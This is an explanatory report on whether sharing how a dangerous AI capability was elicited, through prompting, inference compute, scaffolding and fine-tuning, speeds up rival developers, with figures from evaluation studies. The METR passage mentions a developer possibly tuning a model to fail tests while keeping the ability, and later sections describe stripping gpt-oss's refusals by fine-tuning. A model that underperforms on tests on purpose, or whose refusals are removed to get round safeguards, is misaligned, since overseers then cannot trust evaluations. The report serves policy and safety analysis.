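# Capability spillover when rival AI developers learn how a dangerous capability was elicited

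## What is elicitation, and what does a dangerous-capability finding contain?

In AI governance, capability spillover occurs when a developer's capabilities improve because it received information about a rival's finding. A finding here is a conclusion that a model can do something dangerous, such as break into computer networks. Developers reach these findings through elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. A written record of that work could help a competitor test its own models and pause in time, but it could also teach the competitor to make those models more capable.

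### Developers, evaluations and thresholds

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier AI as particularly capable general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of work, from writing text and code to operating a computer.

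A dangerous-capability evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has an ability that could lead to severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by an industry body that four large developers founded in 2023, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. The cheapest tests compare a new model's scores with those of an older model that developers already consider safe. Others check for a particular skill that experts think attackers are held back by lacking. The most expensive simulate a large part of an attack, sometimes by giving the same task to people with and without access to the model.

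Results of the last kind can depend on whether a study tests writing or practical work. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the practical work.

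A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law calls for stronger safeguards or a pause. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy a weapon of mass destruction. Some policies prescribe the safeguards required once a model reaches a threshold, while others require a second assessment after safeguards are in place.

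Testers have to turn a threshold worded like that into a number before they can compare a test score with it. METR (2024), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an example protocol. Testers run the model on tasks grouped into seven difficulty levels by how long they take a person, from a few minutes to more than a hundred hours. They average the success rates within each level and add the averages to get L. The formula H = 4^L / 60 then converts L into a "horizon" in hours. A model that passes most of the short tasks, half of those lasting one to four hours and a tenth of the day-long ones gets an L of about 3.3, or a horizon of 1.7 hours. Testers adjust the horizon for what further elicitation or a larger model might add, then compare it with the threshold.

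### Why testers push so hard

A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers failed to bring it out (under-elicitation). Nobody can tell which from the score alone.

In guidelines that accompany the protocol, METR (2024) gave three reasons for measuring what a model could do after some improvement, not just what it can do now. First, someone might steal the model, or download it if it is public, and train it further. Second, once a model is on general release, many users will try many approaches, and some will find better ones than the testers did. Third, a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which is harder to do successfully when testers are actively trying to raise the score.

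For similar reasons, some developers keep versions of their models that rarely refuse requests. Ordinary safety training can hide abilities that even attackers with few resources can reach by using prompts that bypass the safeguards or by doing basic further training. The Frontier Model Forum also advises leaving a margin for techniques that outsiders work out in the months after release.

It is less obvious when testers may stop. The standard in METR's protocol is whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the result. In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to raise performance dramatically. A verdict of "below the threshold" is therefore partly a claim about methods the team has not thought of, and a rival with a better method could overturn it without changing the model.

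### The four forms of elicitation

Prompting means choosing the words of a request. Someone who asks a model for a week's holiday plan may get a generic list of sights. The same model will probably produce a better plan if asked to set out the budget and the children's ages first, then draft each day, then check the travel times. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists prompts of this sort, which encourage a model to plan or to split up a task.

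Inference compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Bengio and colleagues illustrate it with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and stays dry until it is drowned. A model that answered directly said "sugar cube". A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, considered a pencil and a candle before settling on coffee beans. Developers also train reasoning models to use these steps well, so the improvement is not due to extra compute alone. Another way to use more inference compute is to have the model answer several times and keep the best attempt.

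Scaffolding is software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes, retry and work in many steps. For the holiday plan, a scaffold might let the model look up train times, list what it has settled, find that a museum closes on Mondays and rearrange the week. METR's 2024 guidelines set a minimum for serious testing: the model should be able to reason step by step, run commands on a computer and read the output, and have some way to handle tasks too long to fit into the text it can process at once.

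Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. Bengio and colleagues mention a general model that a developer trains further on a large collection of radiological images. Fine-tuning is the only one of the four forms that changes the model itself.

In practice, the forms of elicitation overlap. METR describes a model that submits its answer without checking it, with much of its compute budget unused. Fine-tuning can fix this, and so can a scaffold that shows the remaining budget and reminds the model to check. The combined effect of these methods can be large. UK AISI cites research in which elicitation improved a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

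### Coordinated pausing

Suppose the testers succeed and a model crosses a threshold. Its developer can stop, but competitors may be close to building something similar. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme for this situation, in five steps:

1. Developers, or outside auditors, evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses the training and deployment of that model and of similar ones, and restricts access to similar models already in use.
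3. Other developers receive notice of the discovery and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and puts safety precautions in place, perhaps with an auditor's help. The other developers take corresponding measures where appropriate.
5. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest might sit higher than the danger threshold that set off the pause.

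As part of the pause, developers also stop publishing related research in the second and third steps, so that other actors cannot quickly build models with similar capabilities. Alaga and Schuett think developers should arguably stop doing that research as well. They do not specify which research counts as "related" or which models count as "similar".

They describe who sends the notification and by what route, but never list what it should contain. The developer could write to its competitors directly, announce the discovery in public, or go through a third party, such as a regulator, an industry body or a single auditor that works for all the participating companies.

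Alaga and Schuett's proposal contains conflicting hints about how much detail a notice should include. To stay within antitrust law, they advise developers to avoid sharing commercially sensitive information about their models, as far as possible, which favours including little. But they also worry that a leading developer might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors. Their remedy is to make evaluations transparent enough for other researchers to check, which favours including more. The halt on publication is another reason to limit detail, because a notice that explained the whole method would privately give rivals some of the knowledge that the halt is supposed to keep from spreading.

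*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a later reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), is far more specific about what makes a result checkable. They wrote it for developers' published reports on chemical and biological tests and expect it to extend easily to other areas. At a minimum, a report should outline how the testers prompted the model, how they chose among its answers, and what tools, scaffolding and fine-tuning they used. Full marks require much more detail, including the fine-tuning dataset, example prompts where possible, and the limits on computing.

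### An invented finding

In the following invented example, a developer tests a new model's cyberattack skills. The developer's policy sets the threshold at 50% of tasks. The testers start with a plain prompt and add one form of elicitation at a time, keeping the earlier ones.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Against the 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 12% | Below |
| More inference compute | 30% | Below |
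| Scaffolding added | 55% | Above |
| Fine-tuning added | 70% | Above |

A tester who stopped after the second row would have called the model safe. A real report would also give error margins, which might show that 55% is too close to the threshold to support a conclusion. Here, the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold. This is the threshold finding, and its record has six layers.

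| Layer | What it holds here | Use in a rival's safety tests | Use in a rival's products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold crossed | More than 50% of tasks | Shows that there is cause for concern | Little |
| Area | Cyberattack skills | Shows which tests to run | Little |
| Score | 70% at best, with or without the three lower scores | Shows how far over the line the model went | Shows which step paid off most, if the lower scores are there |
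| Computing budget | Limits on time, text and attempts per task | Shows how long to let the model work | Shows how much extra computing is worth buying |
| Scaffolding design | Tools, notes, retry rules and prompts | Allows an equally strong test | Offers a design for more capable agents |
| Fine-tuning recipe | Examples or rewards, and length of training | Allows a test at full strength | Offers a training method to copy |

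The last three layers are the method details, which a rival needs to repeat the test properly and could also use to raise its own models' scores. McCaslin and colleagues note that third parties need many of these details to reproduce a result. They also cite the point that saying only that "custom fine-tuning" took place is much less informative than describing the data and methods, but engineers at a competing company would want that description too.

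The scores can also reveal how a capability was elicited. A reader learns almost nothing about method from a single figure of 70%, but can see from the full set of scores that scaffolding brought the largest jump, 25 percentage points. McCaslin and colleagues recommend this kind of breakdown because it lets outsiders see what drives a model's performance. In their hypothetical example, a score rises from 47.3% to 52.6% with more scaffolding, then to 63.7% with more compute and the best of five attempts.

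Their standard allows developers to leave sensitive details out of the public report if an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, sees them and vouches for the work. They are mainly concerned about malicious users. A competitor differs from those users in having its own frontier model and engineers who could try the elicitation method the same week. CSIS comes closer to addressing the risk from competitors when it asks developers to disclose enough for auditing without enabling misuse or risking the theft of intellectual property.

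Elicitation can also change the model being tested. Alaga and Schuett compare some evaluations to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it. In the invented case, the fine-tuned model in the bottom row did not exist until the testers made it.

How much a rival would gain depends largely on whether a method works on other models and tasks. According to METR's guidelines, if a fix for a simple failure, such as poor tooling or giving up early, works on one set of tasks, it will work on nearly all others. A scaffold built for a cyber test might then also improve a rival's coding assistant. However, METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested these categories of failure by experiment. UK AISI, by contrast, finds from its own testing that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks.

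## How much capability can prompting, scaffolding and fine-tuning add?

How much a rival could gain from the method details depends on how much capability elicitation adds. Measured gains range from nothing to the equivalent of about a year of progress. Much of the variation comes from differences between the starting models. Fine-tuning tends to help most when a model has had little similar training, while the newest models benefit most from large computing budgets.

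### Compute-equivalent gain

Test scores are a poor basis for comparing elicitation methods, because ten extra points on one test may be much harder to win than ten on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed training compute as a common unit, since models with more of it tend to do better at most tasks. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

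1. Measure a model's score without the method, and note its training compute, C.
2. Measure the same model's score with the method.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the method would need to match the higher score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 40% to 55%. If a model without the scaffold would need five times the training compute to score 55%, the gain is 5.

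Davidson and colleagues searched published results for small models that beat larger ones with the help of some method. They ran no experiments of their own. One such model was Toolformer, which its developers had fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times more compute to train. On those questions, tool use therefore improved performance by as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. On general question answering, Toolformer beat only a model with about seven times its training compute.

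Most methods in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20, which matches the range UK AISI cites.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | Above 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 |
| Agent scaffold with memory and retries | Above 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 |
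| Generating 100 answers and picking the best with a second model | Above 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Above 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% | 1 |
| Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | 1 |

Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Davidson and colleagues put the compute for training GPT-4 at around $50 million, of which 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000. The prompting and scaffolding methods needed no training but used far more inference compute, so a rival that copied them would pay more for every task.

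The survey reports little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one benchmark may also not carry over to another. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900-fold on that skill and none on many other language tests. The survey also does not establish how gains add up when developers combine methods, or how they change as models grow. Because researchers seldom publish methods that fail, the sample probably overrepresents large gains.

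The age of the results is a bigger problem. Reasoning models already work step by step without being asked, so a competitor in 2026 would get little of the ninefold gain in the table's top row.

### From compute to months

To turn a gain into time, one has to know how fast models improve anyway. Effective compute combines the two main sources of that improvement. It is training compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data. If it grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^(m/12) in m months. Setting this equal to the gain and solving for m gives:

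months = 12 × ln(gain) / ln(g)

With tenfold yearly growth, ordinary progress would take about 8.4 months (12 × ln 5 / ln 10) to deliver a fivefold gain. Learning the method therefore saves a rival at most that much time, and only three months if the rival would have found the method itself in three months.

Tenfold annual growth now looks like a low estimate. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Multiplying the two central figures gives fiftyfold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, a fivefold gain is equivalent to only 4.9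 months of growth.

Other estimates of this software progress differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of about three to four times a year, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A much higher estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an already achieved level of capability falls, which is roughly the situation of a rival catching up with a leader. The table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in training compute.

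| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Months for a gain of 2 | Months for a gain of 5 | Months for a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Epoch AI's interval) | 10× | 3.6 | 8.4 | 15.6 |
| 4× (Amodei's guess) | 20× | 2.8 | 6.4 | 12.0 |
| 10× (Epoch AI's best guess) | 50× | 2.1 | 4.9 | 9.2 |
| 60× (MIRI's catch-up estimate) | 300× | 1.5 | 3.4 | 6.3 |

Because the formula uses logarithms, large differences in estimated growth produce much smaller differences in the result. Raising the estimate from tenfold to 300-fold growth cuts the value of a fivefold gain by only about 60%.

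A recent acceleration in pretraining progress could greatly reduce the 4.9 months a rival saves by copying the method. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published on how badly 13 of its models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Since early 2026, this error has been falling about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. If each tenfold increase in effective compute still lowers the error by the same amount, effective compute is also growing about seven times faster on a logarithmic scale, and 4.9 months becomes about three weeks. This is a rough calculation from one company's models and one kind of text. A rival whose own progress had not sped up would still save the full 4.9 months.

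The conversion is also partly circular. Epoch AI's estimate includes post-training, the stage at which developers fine-tune models, so better fine-tuning methods contribute to the growth rate against which the formula measures them. The months apply only to the skill tested, so a gain worth five months on cyber tasks does not put a rival five months ahead in everything else.

### Larger computing budgets

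Giving a model more inference compute has recently begun to produce some of the largest gains on record. Older models soon lost track of what they had done and mostly kept failing when given a larger budget. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026) reports tests that the institute ran alongside the security company Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens (short chunks of text that a model reads or writes) per attempt. The newer models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, while the older ones gained less.

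About 8% of UK AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so most of the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured the gain with a time horizon like METR's, but defined it as the length of task, in human working hours, that a model completes 80% of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased frontier models' horizon on narrow cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. UK AISI had earlier found that the frontier horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget. At that rate, a sevenfold increase takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months. The trend is about 60%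 steeper with the larger budget, which would shorten that to about eight months.

Much of this gain involves very little secret knowledge. The method is to spend twenty times more, which a rival could learn from one line of a report, and to use software that summarises earlier work so that the model can keep going.

It also fails on some kinds of task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three Anthropic and three OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. They used one simple scaffold throughout, allowed repeated submissions, and compared scores at the largest budget with scores at the budget published tests usually allow.

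| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points, except HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
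| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large averages each have a margin of error of more than ten points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks. The software gains look tiny partly because testers already allow large token budgets on those benchmarks. UK AISI found that starting from 1 million tokens instead and increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the same two software benchmarks by about 25%. A rival's gain would therefore depend on the token budget it already uses.

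HealthBench is different, because its usual budget is small, yet a budget hundreds of times larger added almost nothing. UK AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In half of the runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. A user without an answer key would see a gain closer to the lower figure.

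Spending more does not improve results on every cyber task. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, with BOTS v1, a benchmark for defensive security work. Success on Cybench rose with the budget. On BOTS v1, the most expensive runs were not reliably the best, because an agent that had already missed the key evidence often spent the extra money on further searches.

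*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports UK AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two longer simulated attacks: a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step one on an industrial control system. Performance rose steadily with the logarithm of compute and did not level off. When McFadyen and colleagues later ran five models on the corporate network attack with up to 100 million tokens, two did level off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview stopped improving after completing most of the steps.

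### Better scaffolds

Scaffolding greatly improved performance compared with a bare prompt, as in the coding result that Davidson and colleagues surveyed. A rival with its own frontier model already has some working scaffold, so spillover depends on how much a better one improves on it.

METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial and generic scaffolds on the same models. The commercial scaffolds are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents built around each company's own models, with much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, which generates several possible actions at each step and carries out the highest-rated one.

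Neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat the generic scaffold it was compared with. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in 14.5%. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result. METR had seen no major improvement from these products in earlier tests either.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to the commercial scaffolds. Their makers designed them for a person who checks in on the work, whereas METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present. METR thought that prompting the model not to give up early might bring moderate gains. Even so, if years of commercial engineering add so little to a simple loop, a scaffold design copied from a rival's finding may not add much more.

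Newer models also seem to benefit less from some kinds of scaffolding. McFadyen and colleagues compared spending a fixed budget on one long attempt with dividing it among ten shorter ones, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the budget helped older models more than newer ones on all five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt than with ten short ones. Allowing repeated submissions also tended to help newer models less on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, because they got more tasks right the first time. These trends are based on six models.

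The newest models may not need a large token budget for tasks that recently required one. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens. That left almost no room for extra elicitation to improve scores, but the longest of those tasks would take a person only 12 hours, and extra elicitation could make more difference on harder ones. McFadyen and colleagues used a single simple scaffold and caution that one built for a particular benchmark can still shift scores substantially.

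### Fine-tuning

A small budget can substantially improve a weak agent's performance on easy tasks. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) gave an imagined attacker eight hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, at a cost of less than $36. The baseline agent, which ran on a model anybody can download, solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students with one attempt at each. Wei and colleagues tried extra attempts, longer runs, revised prompts, a revised scaffold and fine-tuning. The best result was more than 40% above the baseline in relative terms, which would mean a success rate of at least 81%.

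That best result came from prompt changes and depended on being able to restart a task after a failure. Real targets often respond to a failure by locking an account or raising an alarm. Fine-tuning on just 33 of the agent's own successful runs brought a smaller but measurable gain on new puzzles from the same source. Further training made the agent's attempts more alike, so extra attempts helped less.

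When a model starts out weak, a large relative gain can still leave its success rate low. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), fine-tuning nearly quadrupled an open model's success rate on puzzles from a university competition, from 2.0% to 7.7%.

OpenAI had much less success with a stronger model and a far larger assumed budget. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) studied how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss, which OpenAI was about to release for anyone to download. They assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars and used OpenAI's own best training methods.

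In biology, scores rose substantially. Part of the rise came from removing the model's refusals. On one test, the released version scored zero because it would not answer. A competing developer can remove refusals from its own model, so it would learn nothing from that part of the method. Web search accounted for much of the remaining gain. Having the model answer the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not help.

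In cybersecurity, fine-tuning slightly improved the model's performance on professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Every version of the model failed every simulated network attack unless it received hints. None of the other forms of elicitation that Wallace and colleagues then tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set.

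They attribute this to gpt-oss's earlier extensive training in using tools and working through long tasks, which left little for specialised training to add. Its remaining failures were mostly general ones, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. METR's 2024 guidelines treated such failures as simple to fix, but here they persisted despite one of the best-equipped attempts to remove them.

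OpenAI was testing its own product before release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their scaffolds basic. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that even after this fine-tuning, the larger model did not reach the "High" capability threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity.

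### Which gains carry over to another developer's model

The simplest methods transfer best between developers' models. McFadyen and colleagues used the same budgets, summarising software and rules for resubmitting answers on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, with no adjustments for either company's. Repeated submissions raised average scores on all five benchmarks.

Scaffolds are less certain to carry over to another developer's model. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe, so a developer that copied its rival's best scaffold could get worse results than with its own. UK AISI also found that methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks.

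A developer that fine-tunes a model keeps the improved version, so a report can pass on only the training data and the procedure. In OpenAI's study, Wallace and colleagues tested how much such data can help another model by training gpt-oss on successful runs from a stronger internal model, a forerunner of OpenAI's o3. The cyber scores of gpt-oss did not improve, even when it first reworded the material in its own style. Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, had found a gain of about 10 when a small model learned from a larger one's explanations. That small model was older and less thoroughly trained, which is probably why it had more to learn. Both models in OpenAI's test were its own, so the result is only indirect evidence about rivals.

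The receiving model also has to be good enough to use the method. Davidson and colleagues noted that many methods start to work only once a model is large enough, and the older models UK AISI tested gained relatively little from amounts of inference compute that newer ones used well. A developer well behind the leader might therefore gain less than one close to the frontier from learning that a method used a lot of inference compute. Fine-tuning data could help the developer further behind more, since a less developed model has more left to learn.

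None of these experiments tests the case that matters most for sharing a threshold finding, in which one frontier developer receives another's full method and applies it to a model its own engineers have already worked to improve. The 5- to 20-fold gains in the 2023 survey are probably too high for such a rival, because they compare using a method with not using it. The rival would gain only the difference between the shared method and its own best method. If that difference were a factor of 2, it would equal about two months of growth at fiftyfold a year. If it were similar to the difference METR found between commercial and generic scaffolds, it could be close to zero.

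## What would a rival learn that it would not soon find out anyway?

Capability spillover is only what a shared finding adds to what the rival would have discovered, bought, copied or heard anyway. If the rival's engineers would have worked out a method next week, learning it today helps the rival very little, even if the method raises test scores a lot.

### A simple model

Three quantities determine the size of the spillover:

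- **g** is the number of months of ordinary progress that the method is worth, such as the 4.9 months calculated above for a fivefold gain.
- **s** is the share of that gain that carries over to the rival's models, from 0 to 1.
- **T** is the number of months the rival would otherwise take to get the method.

Sharing then puts the rival g × s months ahead of its own path. The lead lasts only T months, because by then the rival would have had the method anyway. With g = 6, s = 0.5 and T = 4, the rival is three months ahead for four months.

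As with the earlier conversion to months, the rival cannot save more time than it would have needed to find the method itself, so the most it can save is the smaller of g × s and T. The first row of this table is the example above, and the other rows use invented values.

| g | s | T | Size of lead (months) | How long it lasts (months) | Most time saved (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
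| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 4 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |

### Why a lead in AI research may not fade

The model assumes that the rival's two paths meet again after T months. They may not if the capability is AI research itself, because the rival can use the method to make other discoveries while it is ahead.

If the method makes a rival's research 25% faster, and the rival would have found it on its own after four months, learning it now lets the rival do five months' worth of research in those four. After that, it would have worked at the faster speed anyway, but it keeps the extra month of results. If each month of extra progress also speeds up later research by 5%, the gap grows by 5% a month and reaches 1.8 months after another year.

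Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how frontier developers can run more copies of the best AI systems to speed up their own research, which could widen the gap in capabilities between companies even if the gap in computing power stays the same. So a rival with few chips would gain less from a shared method for automating research than a rival with many.

Leads in other areas can also bring lasting advantages. A company that sells a better coding assistant for four months may win customers and spend the revenue on chips. This is slower and less certain than using the capability directly for research.

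### How far behind rivals are

There seem to be no direct measurements of T for an elicitation method. The closest evidence is the lag between different developers' models.

The leading companies' models are close in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported October's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Google's best model scored 166, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's best each scored 169. Epoch AI had earlier found that an average gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of four months, so 3 points would be about six weeks. In the newsletter's November issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a new record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which was 5 points above October's leaders, or about two and a half months at the same rate.

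Most published estimates are of how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed models, which developers keep on their own servers. Epoch AI finds when closed models first reached the best open model's current score. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* makes a similar comparison on cyber tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers a test by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones.

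| Source | What it compares | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| UK AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 | About 8 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 |
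| *How far behind are open models?* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 |

The longer lag on private questions suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than their general ability would predict. The lag also varies with task length. UK AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on short cyber tasks, but got only as far as a model almost seven months older on the institute's 32-step network attack. UK AISI made no special effort to elicit the models' capabilities and thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, so better elicitation might close part of the measured gap.

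Rivals also catch up faster in some skills than in others. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of building the visible parts of websites. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In cybersecurity, however, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the model significantly below the most recent frontier systems. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind overall, and at least four. He added that the gap was shorter in months than before, but that each month now contained more progress.

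A lag between models can be longer than T, because a follower may already know a method but lack the chips to use it. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The lag also includes the time the follower needs to build its model. If a rival's model arrives four months after the leader's and training took three of those months, learning the method on the first day would have saved only one month. A new scaffold or a larger token budget needs no training run, so a rival could use it almost at once.

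T can also be longer than the lag. Published lags usually run from one release to another, but a developer may reach a threshold finding well before release, or decide not to release the model. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that most estimates measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability, not how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. T depends on the latter, which nobody can observe yet.

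### Leaks and staff moves

Companies in other industries have long had trouble keeping technical secrets. In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly information reached their rivals. Rivals generally learned how a new product or process worked within about a year. They learned of a decision to develop one after about 12 to 18 months on average.

*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* tracks citations and finds much longer delays, 3.3 years for science to spread between firms and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after somebody has used an idea and published the result, so Mansfield's figures are probably closer to T. Even his one-year figure is longer than the lags between AI models. Using it in the worked example would make the rival's three-month lead last 12 months instead of four.

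AI companies often hire each other's staff. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) reports, citing the research firm Zeki, that of the people who left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Somebody who has run a set of tests can tell a new employer which approaches failed as well as which one worked.

DeepMind has tried to slow the flow of knowledge to rivals. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some departing staff out of the industry for months, and some senior researchers for a full year on pay. DeepMind presumably expects some of their knowledge to still be valuable after that time. The contracts may also discourage people from leaving.

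Epoch AI notes that knowledge also spreads informally, through gossip between researchers and attempts to reconstruct a rival's work from public information. Several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, it adds. But developers that know about an innovation still need to do research. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. Larger developers also pick up innovations from smaller ones, so leaks do not always help the company that is behind.

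### Learning from a rival's outputs

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can send questions to another company's model, keep the useful answers and train its own model on them. The developer can give its model an ability this way without knowing how the other company produced it.

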